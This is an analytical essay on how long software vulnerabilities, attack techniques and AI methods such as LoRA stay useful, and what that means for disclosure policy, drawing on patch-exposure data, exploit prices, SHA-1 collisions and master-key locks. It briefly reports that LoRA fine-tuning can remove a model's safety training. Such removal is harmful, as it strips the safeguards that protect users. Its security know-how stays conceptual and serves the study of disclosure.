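# How the lifetime of information affects the decision to publish software flaws and AI methods

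## What kinds of finding are compared, and why does their lifetime matter?

Researchers who find a flaw in a piece of software, or a new way to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, have to decide whether to publish it, when, and in how much detail. Publication helps people who defend systems or build on the work, but it also helps people who want to do harm. The long-standing practice in computer security is to warn the maker of the software, give it time to write a repair, and then tell everyone. This practice rests on the expectation that the published flaw will work on fewer and fewer machines as users install the repair. AI researchers have borrowed much of the same reasoning for their own findings, but it is not clear that the expectation applies to AI methods, since nobody can issue a repair for a training method.

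### Two findings from 2021

Apache HTTP Server is a free program that delivers web pages. It should give visitors files only from folders that its owner has made public. Version 2.4.49 had an error in the code that tidies up web addresses. Attackers could use a specially written address to reach files outside those folders and, on some set-ups, run commands on the machine, according to *CVE-2021-41773*, the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The flaw was reported on 29 September 2021 and a fix was released on 4 October. *Apache Releases Security Update for Apache HTTP Server* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that attackers were already using the flaw. The first fix was incomplete, and a second followed on 7 October. Klinkhamer (2021) reports in *Apache HTTP 2.4.49 Path Traversal and File Disclosure* that a Dutch group that scans the internet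 for weak systems and writes to their owners found 10,269 vulnerable hosts on 6 October and 158 on 1 December.

People kept trying to exploit the flaw, although it worked on fewer servers than before. In July 2024, almost three years on, CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* still listed it among the flaws that a North Korean state group had researched. A year later, Baines's *The Linuxsys Cryptominer* described an attacker who tried it repeatedly on a decoy server, hoping to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's machine.

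The other finding dates from June 2021. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and adapting it to a new task (fine-tuning) ordinarily means adjusting all of them. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method that adjusts far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weights unchanged, adds two thin tables beside a large table of weights, and trains only the thin ones. Multiplied together, they give a correction with the same dimensions as the large table. For a table of *n* rows and *m* columns and a chosen small number *r*, training adjusts *r*(*n* + *m*) numbers instead of *nm*. If *n* and *m* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the paper claims a cut in trained numbers by a factor of up to 10,000 and in graphics-card memory by a factor of three.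 The paper came with working code.

LoRA, the 2021 method, still worked in 2025 and had become easier to use. In *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024) sorted a literature that they described as growing exponentially, including variants that perform better, variants that need less computing, and ways of combining several LoRA modules in one model. By September 2025, according to *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025), a growing number of ready-made modules were publicly available.

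LoRA is a fine-tuning method, not an attack, and most of its uses are harmless or beneficial. But fine-tuning can also weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports this effect for LoRA and several other fine-tuning methods, and proposes what it calls a patch. The patch protects people who want to keep the safety training, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove that training will leave the patch out. Defenders can use LoRA too. The experiments in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) use it to teach refusals to models built for step-by-step reasoning. When a finding stays useful for a long time, its good uses therefore last longer as well as its harmful ones.

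Two cases chosen for their contrast cannot establish a rule, and the Apache flaw was easy to remove. It affected only one recent version, so owners could install a newer or older one. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, still left nearly 200,000 servers and devices vulnerable in January 2017, Data Center Knowledge reported.

### Flaws, techniques and methods

The Apache error is a *vulnerability*, a specific flaw in a specific piece of software that an attacker can use. An *exploit* is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a *patch* is a change to the software that removes it. A vulnerability is a *zero-day* while no patch exists, and an *N-day* once the patch is out but not installed on every machine. The Apache flaw went from zero-day to N-day in October 2021, and the cryptocurrency miner of 2025 exploited N-days.

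*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the maker of the software first and the public after a fix or a deadline. The wait before the public is told is called an *embargo*. Apache publishes these dates for its web server. In autumn 2026, a scanner operated by the AI company Anthropic found a critical flaw in the server's module for HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol. Anthropic reported the flaw on 26 October, researchers at Google reported it on 3 November, and Apache released a patch on 11 November, sixteen days after the first report. Nobody knew of a public exploit when Root.cz reported the flaw. Embargoes can last much longer. Apache received a report of a moderate flaw on 27 April 2026 and released the patch on 1 October.

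An *attack technique* is a general way of attacking a whole class of systems, as opposed to one flaw in one product. In their advisory on the North Korean group, CISA and its partners list both. They identify single vulnerabilities by CVE number, such as CVE-2021-41773, and techniques by their number in ATT&CK, a public list that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Breaking in through a flawed public-facing server is one ATT&CK entry, and extracting stored passwords from a machine is another. After a patch fixes one vulnerability, the group can use the same technique with another of the more than forty vulnerabilities in the advisory.

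A *training method*, such as LoRA, is a procedure for giving an AI model an ability or for reducing the resources needed to do so. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run and modify. A laboratory may publish a method and keep the weights private, or release the weights and say little about how it made them, and different people benefit in each case.

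### Three lifetimes

Two researchers can both be right when one argues that a finding will not stay secret for long anyway and the other that it will remain dangerous for decades, because a finding's secrecy and its danger can last for different lengths of time.

A finding's *time in secret* runs from its discovery until people outside the finder's circle have it. An embargo is an attempt to control this period, and it fails if someone else discovers the same thing before the embargo ends.

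The *working life* of a finding is how long it remains usable once public. For a vulnerability, this can be measured by *exposure*, the share of targets on which an attack still works at a given time, and by the *half-life* of that exposure, the time it takes to fall by half. A training method has no such population of targets. People stop using it only when a better method appears, and a better method does not reduce the risk of misuse.

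Finally, the *counterfactual window* is the time during which publication makes a difference, compared with the finder keeping quiet. It opens on the day of publication and closes when the people concerned would have had the finding anyway or when the finding stops working, whichever comes first. If *L* is the working life and *T* is the time until others would have found and spread it, the window lasts roughly as long as the smaller of *L* and *T*. A bug that works for two months and that nobody else would have found for three years has a window of two months. A method that works for twenty years but that another laboratory would have published in six months has a window of six months, which is only three times as long as the bug's even though the method works for 120 times as long.

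This is a simplification. *T* is not the same for everyone, since a group that discovers something may keep it private. Early publication also lets *follow-up work* (the later research and tools that make a method cheaper, stronger or easier to use) start sooner, and some of that lead may persist after others would have caught up.

The window applies to benefits as well. The HTTP/2 flaw had been in the code since version 2.4.55 before two teams reported it eight days apart. If Anthropic had not reported it, the Apache team would have heard about it from Google on 3 November. Anthropic's report therefore gave defenders about eight extra days, assuming the Apache team would have worked just as fast on Google's. Apache credits ten finders for another 2026 flaw, which let some local users read files they should not see. Lists of credited finders can't show how many attackers had found either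 flaw.

For LoRA, no date shows how long the window was. The paper compares the method with adapters, an earlier way of training small parts added to a model, so related ideas had already been published. That makes a very long window less likely, but it does not show that the window was short.

### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) also begins with the question of whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. It followed a public argument over OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2, in which both sides drew on computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only whether disclosing a finding does more to promote its misuse or to prevent it. They set aside accidents and economic and scientific benefits, so a finding that does badly on their test may still be worth publishing.

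Two things matter on the attackers' side. The first is counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have made the discovery themselves or got it from other attackers. Publication by other researchers is deliberately excluded. The second is whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and a good deal of further knowledge. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, who can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

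The same two considerations apply to defenders, who may already know of the problem or be unable to act on a warning. It also matters how many people would start working on a solution and, above all, whether one exists, which may depend on whether the weakness is superficial or part of the system's basic design. Any solution then has to reach everyone affected. The operator of a website can change its code for every visitor at once. But when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using master-keyed locks, one building at a time.

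Software does well on this test. Patches are often easy to write and take only weeks, automatic updates deliver many of them, and Shevlane and Dafoe add that a patch fully resolves the vulnerability. Attackers would often have found the flaw anyway, because bugs are in constant supply and easier to find than scientific discoveries. There is therefore a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. The Apache flaw of 2021 fits this a little less well, because the first patch failed and some owners evidently never installed the second. Still, there was a specific flaw to fix, and most of those who were told about it seem to have fixed it.

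Publishing AI research may help defenders less, because misuse of AI often exploits social arrangements that are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible to change overnight. Detection also has limits. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles so that researchers can study the threat. Its developers found that articles which slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector got many new examples to learn from. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor ordinary calls. Publication also tells defenders less when they are large technology companies with their own research staff, because they are the most likely to have made the discovery themselves. The tentative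 conclusion is that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion rests on examples and analogies, not measurements.

The attackers who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this group a "Goldilocks zone". The range of skill it covers depends on what is published. It extends almost to the most skilled attackers if only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, and almost to the least skilled if the publication includes an exploit that anyone can run. An insight mainly helps people who were already close to the discovery, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

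Baines calls the exploitation of the old Apache flaw straightforward and puts the mining operation's visible income at about eight dollars a day, which would hardly justify costly research into new flaws. The North Korean group that also exploited the flaw is a less clear case, because it builds its own malicious software but, according to CISA, looks up vulnerabilities once they appear in the public database. People who might be able to find a flaw themselves may prefer to read about one. If so, the zone includes more capable attackers than ability alone would suggest.

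Shevlane and Dafoe define the zone at a single moment, but its boundaries shift over time. Follow-up work turns a paper into code and then into a tool, so less skilled people can use it. Meanwhile expertise spreads, and more people could have made the discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe do consider follow-up work, and recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to grow out of it. But their argument rests mainly on how hard social systems are to fix, rather than on time, so it applies poorly to a finding like LoRA, which doesn't attack any particular habit or institution. Unlike the Apache flaw, LoRA doesn't become less useful as people install updates. The argument from lifetime extends theirs to findings of this sort. The two arguments are also connected, because a remedy that is hard to carry out spreads slowly, and a finding keeps working wherever the remedy hasn't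 been applied. The master-key attack of 2003, for example, still works in any building whose owner kept the old locks.

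## How fast does a disclosed software bug lose its value to attackers?

A software patch is much easier to install than a new set of locks, and most owners eventually install it. Bugs also stop being useful to attackers when old machines go out of service, when security firms write rules that detect an exploit, or when programmers unknowingly remove a flaw.

Estimates of how fast a disclosed bug loses its value to attackers range from weeks to years, mainly because researchers use different start and end points. Some measure how long a bug stays secret. Others look at what criminals pay for an exploit, how many machines remain vulnerable after a warning, or when the first attack occurs.

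### Why exploits stop working

A cyberweapon can be used more than once because patching takes several steps, according to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*. The victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw it used and take the weapon apart to learn how to recognize it before anyone can write and install a patch. Meanwhile, the attacker can use the weapon again on other targets, or even on the same one. A researcher who reports a bug to the software's maker spares everyone the early steps, but each owner still has to install the patch. That can be slow because administrators first need to check that the patch works and won't disrupt the business, as Fuentes and Ding point out in *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, a study for the security company Trend Micro.

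Some machines will never get a patch because the maker has stopped updating the product. Ablon and Bogart (2017) call the bugs in such products "immortal" in their RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Exposure to them falls only as fast as owners replace their equipment, which can take many years.

A detection rule blocks an exploit without fixing the bug. An intrusion prevention system compares incoming traffic with the patterns of known attacks and drops whatever matches. Operators who cannot update their industrial control systems use such filters instead of a patch. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* hypothesises that people who attack at scale keep only one reliable exploit for each version of a program. If so, a filter for that exploit removes much of the threat from them, even though they could switch to another bug in the same program. It would do less against a spy targeting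 a particular factory.

Programmers can also remove a bug by accident when they rewrite part of a program for an unrelated reason. Ablon and Bogart call such bugs "code refactor" vulnerabilities and liken them to zombies, because the exploit fails on the latest version but still works on older ones. The programmers don't know they removed a security flaw, so nobody warns the people who run the older versions.

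Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in degree and in kind because their ability to do harm is so temporary. How long that ability lasts depends on the vulnerability, the attacker's access to the target, the payload (the code that does the damage), and who is attacking and defending. Smeets concludes that this favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing what they lose. He also suggests that it may explain why states use cyberweapons less than spying tools. A patch removes only the vulnerability, so the attacker may be able to use the same payload with a different bug.

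### Using an exploit before it expires

Someone who holds an exploit that may stop working has to choose between using it now and saving it for a better occasion. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model this choice mathematically in *Timing of cyber conflict*. They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Its *stealth*, *S*, is the chance that it still works next year if the holder uses it now, and its *persistence*, *P*, is the same chance if the holder doesn't use it. The holder knows this year's stakes but not future ones, and so picks a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high.

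Let *q* be the probability that the stakes in a given year reach the threshold, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the discount on anything that comes a year later. The value *V* of the exploit is then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*.

In a year of use, the holder gains *G* and still has the exploit afterwards with probability *S*. In a year of waiting, the holder gains nothing and still has it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

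*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)],

and the best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest.

In Axelrod and Iliev's worked example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If persistence is only 0.1, the holder does best to use the exploit at once whatever the stakes, which makes it worth 3.66. Waiting for stakes of 6 would reduce its value to 1.09. If persistence is 1, the holder does best to wait for stakes of at least 4, and the exploit is worth 7.69.

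In this model, a published patch lowers *P* for everyone who was saving an exploit for that bug, and so lowers the best threshold for using it. A state that had been waiting for a crisis now has a reason to strike within days. Disclosure may therefore bring some attacks forward while reducing the number of machines they can reach. Criminals who steal card numbers have less reason to change their plans, because their stakes hardly vary from year to year. In the model, they should use an exploit as soon as they have it and for as long as it works.

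Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant in Natanz. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, and they infer that its persistence was low and that its makers were under pressure to use it quickly. Its persistence may have been higher than they infer. At the rediscovery rate RAND later measured, about 5.7% a year, four independent bugs would have a roughly 79% chance of all remaining undiscovered for a year. But the stakes were so high that immediate use is the best choice in the model either way, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of expiry.

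### How long bugs stay secret

Ablon and Bogart's figures come from a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Researchers rarely get to see such collections. Ablon and Bogart call its owner BUSBY, a group that supplied the kind of exploits governments buy. More than half of the underlying bugs were still publicly unknown when the data ended in March 2016.

Ablon and Bogart used survival statistics to estimate how long an exploit lasts after a researcher first discovers the bug. The average was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about eighteen months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of bug nor the platform predicted a long life, although the sample may have been too small to show a link. Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on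 average.

They also counted how often other people found and disclosed the same bugs. This happened to 5.76% of the collection in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90 days, and 40% over the whole fourteen years. A steady loss of 5.76% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years, so the yearly figure alone does not explain the average of 6.9 years. The yearly rate varied so much that its standard deviation was larger than the figure itself, and other people found bugs faster after 2008 than before.

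Bugs may have stayed secret for so long because they are very hard to find, or because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. Ablon and Bogart note that a government could use either explanation to justify keeping a bug to itself. If bugs are hard to find, an adversary is unlikely to discover the same one. If they are plentiful, a patch protects people only modestly, because the adversary will probably have another bug. The argument for disclosure is that someone else might still find the bug, and the consequences for everyone who runs the software could be severe.

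The 6.9-year figure measures how long a bug stays secret, so it can't be used to estimate how long the bug stays dangerous after publication. Some other figures for a bug's lifespan aren't comparable with it. A later RAND report, for example, measures from when the flaw enters the software to when a system running it is patched.

### What happens after the patch

Prices on criminal forums give a rough idea of how much value an exploit loses when its bug becomes public. Fuentes and Ding followed such forums from January 2019 to December 2020. In February 2020, a seller on a Russian-language forum asked $20,000 for a zero-day exploit against Zyxel storage devices. Zyxel released a patch about two weeks later. By May another seller was asking $10,000, and in August a forum user offered up to $2,000. Fuentes and Ding describe this as a fall from $20,000 to $2,000 in six months, although it compares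 a seller's asking price with a buyer's bid. Other exploits lost less. The price of one for a 2018 flaw in an operating system's core fell from $10,000 to $5,000 in two months, and the price of one for the online-shop software Magento fell from $10,000 to $7,000 over a few months.

Prices probably fall faster than harm does. Once a bug is public, other people can write exploits for it, so the original seller loses their monopoly even if nobody has installed the patch. Some N-day exploits on these forums cost $40, and people occasionally gave them away. A free exploit that many criminals have and that works on a third of machines may do more damage than an expensive one that works on every machine but has a single careful owner. Old exploits also keep selling. Of those on offer, 22% were for vulnerabilities disclosed in 2017 or earlier, and one seller charged $15 each for exploits, including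 one for Microsoft Excel 2007.

The share of machines still vulnerable is a more direct measure. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, records how long these flaws remain on the machines it monitors. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion of these records, counting each flaw on each machine as one instance. In 2025, 35% of instances were still unfixed 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, up from 27% the year before.

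Exposure falls steeply in the first weeks after a flaw is listed, then levels off. With 35% of instances still open 28 days after the listing, the half-life over that period is about 18 days. Exposure to the Apache flaw of 2021 fell faster, with a half-life of about nine days between the two Dutch scans. If the 18-day half-life held, only about 1% of instances would remain open after four months, but Abbasi reports that 9%, or some 47 million, have no near-term prospect of closing.

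Verizon used these records in its annual report on data breaches, which also gives figures for whole organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026), the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed 26% of the catalogued flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. These figures are compatible with the much better curve for single instances, because a company that patches 999 of its 1,000 affected machines has closed nearly all its instances but has not fully fixed the flaw. If organisations never fully fixed most flaws, the 43-day median presumably covers only the ones they did, and the typical wait is longer.

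Abbasi attributes the decline to volume. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from the conclusion that manual patching can't keep up. But its records cover machines that somebody pays to monitor, so patching across all machines may well be worse.

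Attackers lose interest in a bug more slowly as it ages. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the report, gives Verizon's estimate of how likely attackers are to use a catalogued flaw again. The probability falls by about half after 30 days, by half again after 90 days, and by half once more after about nine months. After a year, it is about the same as for a flaw that nobody has exploited.

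Old flaws are still dangerous as a group. CyberScoop reports that attackers used 65% of the more than 1,500 flaws in the catalogue during the previous year, or roughly a thousand. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted only 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025. The counts use different criteria, but the gap is so wide that most of the thousand must have been older flaws. Attackers may be unlikely to use an old flaw in any given week but still use it at some point during a year.

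EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service, shows how long a disclosed bug can remain useful to attackers. Microsoft released a patch about two months before criminals used the exploit in May 2017 to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands a ransom. Owners who had installed the patch were safe. Yet Fuentes and Ding report that WannaCry was the malware Trend Micro detected most often in 2020, and that the search engine Shodan still listed more than 650,000 vulnerable devices in June 2021. WannaCry copies itself from machine to machine, so it can keep spreading without anyone deciding to attack.

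### Attacks that begin before the patch

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the *time to exploit*, the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A negative number means the first attack came before the patch, on average. Kutscher (2026) takes the figure as a sign that attacks now routinely precede patches, in *M-Trends 2026*.

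A bug still loses value to attackers as owners install the patch, even when the time to exploit is negative, meaning that attacks begin before the patch is released. Suppose that exposure halves every 18 days from the release of the patch. An attacker who starts 63 days after the release finds about a tenth of the machines still vulnerable. An attacker who starts a week before the release finds all of them vulnerable and can continue attacking throughout the decline. The earlier start greatly increases total harm, but exposure falls at the same rate once the patch is out.

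The average can also fall below zero because attackers used a few bugs for months before a patch, even if most first attacks come after one. According to jcmunera's summary, 29% of the flaws added to CISA's catalogue in 2025 were exploited before public disclosure, and the rest apparently were not. A patch can also attract new attackers to a bug that others were already using. Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day in 2025, and three more groups exploit it after the patches came out in late July.

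The harm from publishing a flaw comes from new attackers, like the three later SharePoint groups, who might never have had the exploit otherwise. Attacks before disclosure aren't part of that harm.

### What AI does to the curve

AI models can now find bugs much faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the candidate vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the count was 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the software's maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review. The maintainers had patched 629, about one in eight of the reported findings.

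Findings wait in two queues. The first holds those that nobody outside Anthropic and its reviewers knows about, and Anthropic says that human review limits the pace. The second holds bugs that have been reported to maintainers but not yet fixed. The patched share of one in eight probably makes the second queue look worse than it is, because many reports are recent, some of the unreviewed ones may be wrong, and maintainers will decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing. The share also overstates progress, because Anthropic counts a bug as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, before the slow process of installing it on every machine begins.

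Anthropic also keeps a ledger that lets outsiders check its claims later without learning about the bugs now. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that nobody can use to recover them. When the disclosure period ends and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries at the start of November.

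Long patch queues matter because other people can also use AI models to find the bugs. RAND's rediscovery rate of under 6% a year comes from a time when people did most of the searching with their own methods and tools. If many people run similar models on the same code, they may find the same bugs, and a bug that waits a year for a patch would be less likely to stay secret. This is a guess about a rate that nobody could have measured in 2016. Maintainers are already under strain. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including the one for the data-transfer tool cURL, to a backlog too large for anyone to handle.

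AI may also shorten the time between a patch and an exploit for it. An attacker can compare the program before and after the patch to see what changed and work out how to attack the old version. Ablon and Bogart found that skilled developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit, and nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less. If the share of machines still vulnerable halves every 18 days, about 96% are vulnerable after one day and about 43% after 22 days. Cutting the work from 22 days to one would therefore let those developers start with a little more than twice as many targets. Their gain is limited because they were already fast, and people who could not otherwise have written the exploit would gain much more.

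Attack data from 2025 show some acceleration but don't tie it to AI. Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, which could partly reflect how quickly CISA adds entries. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to overloaded patching than to AI, though new models will probably make it worse. Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study 793 malicious users of Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. According to jcmunera, these users asked mostly about old techniques, and 55 known malicious programs already used the median technique. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. These observations are of older models, so they are weak evidence about attackers who use the models that produced Anthropic's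 queue.

Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. For reports made from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of disclosing critical and high-severity bugs publicly 30 days after the report and other bugs after 45 days, or when a patch is released if that comes sooner. The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. For bugs that attackers are already using, the target is 7 days, with a possible extension of another 7.

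A short deadline makes sense if other people are likely to find the bug soon, since a long embargo then mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. It also puts pressure on maintainers who are slow for no good reason. But if maintainers are slow because they have too many reports, the deadline will expire on bugs that have no patch. Attackers can then use the published bugs, and the bugs' value to them won't start to fall because users have no patch to install. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing with each project on a pace the project can sustain, and by including a suggested patch where possible.

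Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The Qualys curve for 2025 shows about a third of instances still unfixed at that point. CISA had publicly warned about those flaws, and owners may take longer to fix a bug that nobody is known to have exploited.

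## Does a published attack technique ever expire?

When a maintainer patches one of the bugs on Anthropic's list, attackers lose that bug but keep what they know about exploiting others like it. The Apache flaw was a single error and LoRA is a general method, so comparing them doesn't show that only findings about software expire. Researchers have published general methods of attacking software and door locks that kept working for decades, and AI companies have fixed single flaws in their models within a few months.

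### Memory corruption

Many C and C++ programs reserve a fixed amount of memory for an input and never check whether the input fits. If it doesn't, the excess overwrites whatever the program stored next to that memory, which can include the location of the next instruction to run. An attacker who controls the input may then be able to take over the program. The Morris worm spread through the early internet partly this way in 1988. In 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published a tutorial, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", from which any competent programmer could learn the technique.

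Patching one such overflow does not prevent the next, so engineers built defences against the whole class. From 1998, compilers could place a check value in front of the stored location, so that an overflow would damage the check value first and the program would stop. Operating systems later stopped running instructions from memory meant for data, and began loading programs at random addresses that an attacker would have to guess. Attackers adapted, for instance by reusing instructions already in the program to get round the ban on running data.

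The technique still works, but it takes more skill than in 1996, and an attacker often needs a second flaw to get past the defences. EternalBlue, which criminals used to spread WannaCry 21 years after the tutorial, also exploited a memory-corruption flaw in Windows. Newer programming languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind, but only in code written or rewritten in them.

### Collisions in MD5 and SHA-1

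It is hard to say how much harder memory corruption has become, but researchers can put prices on attacks on hash functions. A hash function computes a short string, like those in Anthropic's ledger, from a file of any length. Digital signatures use hash functions because the signer signs a document's hash instead of the whole document. If somebody can produce a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash (a *collision*), a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Collisions always exist, since there are more possible documents than hashes, so security depends on how hard they are to find. For a hash of *n* bits, finding one by trial and error takes about 2 to the power of *n*/2 computations, or 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1, a function with 160-bit hashes that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 1995.

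Leurent and Peyrin trace the attack's development in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. In 2004 researchers proposed a way to find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ computations, some two thousand times fewer than by trial and error. This still took so much computation that nobody published a collision until 2017. The 2017 collision cost $110,000 in rented computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It's Finally Time to Ditch It*. By early 2020 Leurent and Peyrin had cut the computation by a factor of about eleven and could produce a collision for about $11,000 on cheap graphics cards.

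An ordinary collision is of limited use to a forger, who has little control over what the two documents contain. In a *chosen-prefix* collision, the forger picks two meaningful beginnings and computes endings that make the hashes match. This attack improved even faster. Between 2013 and 2019, the computation needed by the best published method for SHA-1 fell by a factor of about a thousand, and a year later Leurent and Peyrin reduced it by another factor of about thirteen. They estimated the cost at $45,000, but paid $75,000 because graphics cards were more expensive at the time and they wasted some time on preparation. With 900 cards running for two months, they made two encryption keys with the same SHA-1 hash, one under an attacker's name and one under a victim's. Anyone who certified the attacker's key would unknowingly have certified the victim's name as well.

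Part of the SHA-1 attack also reuses an approach that researchers developed to find chosen-prefix collisions in MD5, an older function from 1992. By 2009, they could use these collisions to set up a fake certificate authority. Browsers trust certificate authorities to vouch for websites. Some systems combined MD5 and SHA-1 in the hope that an attacker could not break both, but Leurent and Peyrin estimate that breaking both would cost only $720,000.

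Nobody could patch SHA-1, because its weakness lies in its design, but people could stop using it. NIST had published a replacement, SHA-2, in 2002, two years before the attack. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for digital signatures from the end of 2013. Yet in early 2020, about 17% of servers for SSH, the remote-login protocol, still used SHA-1 to sign the opening exchange of a connection, and 18% of top-level internet domains (such as .com) still used it to sign their address records. Leurent and Peyrin blame the cost of migration and the long wait for a real collision, which made the danger seem theoretical.

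If nearly all SSH servers relied on SHA-1 in 2004 and 17% still did in 2020, the half-life of that reliance was about six years. This figure is rough, and many owners will have dropped SHA-1 only because they upgraded for other reasons, but it is more than a hundred times the 18-day half-life for the flaws in CISA's catalogue.

A bug is most dangerous in the weeks around its disclosure, when most machines are still vulnerable. With SHA-1, nearly everyone was exposed in 2004, but the attack was too expensive to carry out. Between 2017 and 2020 the price of a collision fell tenfold. If exposure halved every six years, it would have fallen by less than a third in that time. The danger from a published technique can therefore grow for years, as long as follow-up work lowers its cost faster than users abandon the target.

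Developers could still protect individual products. Leurent and Peyrin reported that the encryption program GnuPG accepted SHA-1 certifications, and the problem received a CVE number like any other vulnerability. The current version of GnuPG then stopped accepting them, but the older branch continued to use SHA-1 by default. The developers of Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, added a tool that recognises documents made with the known attacks. Each repair protects the users of one program, but the technique itself still works.

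### Master-keyed locks

The remedy for the 2003 attack on master-keyed locks spread even more slowly than the replacement for SHA-1. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) explained that anyone with a single lock and its ordinary key could make the master key for the whole building, using a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys. He considered virtually all mechanical master-keyed systems vulnerable, at least in theory. He could offer only partial remedies short of replacing the locks.

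Owners could buy locks whose blank keys were meant to be hard to obtain, but Blaze doubted this would help much because other suppliers often sold the blanks. They could also give each floor or department its own master key, so a forged one would open fewer doors. A few lock designs resisted the attack altogether, but they were not widely used, and switching to one meant replacing the old locks.

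The technique was much older than its publication. After newspapers reported on Blaze's paper, angry locksmiths wrote to him that everybody in the trade knew the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), he calls these complaints inconsistent. He adds that, from what people had told him, the industry had known of the problem for over half a century without warning its customers. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, said the techniques were more than a hundred years old. His example, working out a hotel's master key from four or five room keys, takes more keys than Blaze's attack and may not be quite the same method.

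The locksmiths' two complaints can both be partly true. Burglars and locksmiths may have known the trick while most people who carried an office key did not, and those people could do something new after reading about it. But decades of secrecy had not made the attack any weaker. Blaze argues that secrecy made things worse, because customers who had never heard of the risk had no reason to pay for the resistant locks, which failed on the market. Nobody recorded how often the method was used before or after 2003, so nobody can check whether publication reduced the harm. Publication did at least give owners a reason to replace their locks.

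### AI flaws that one company can fix

A locksmith has to visit every building to replace a flawed lock, and a software patch has to be installed on every affected machine. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers only has to change the model once. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT because users send their requests to its servers instead of running their own copies of the model.

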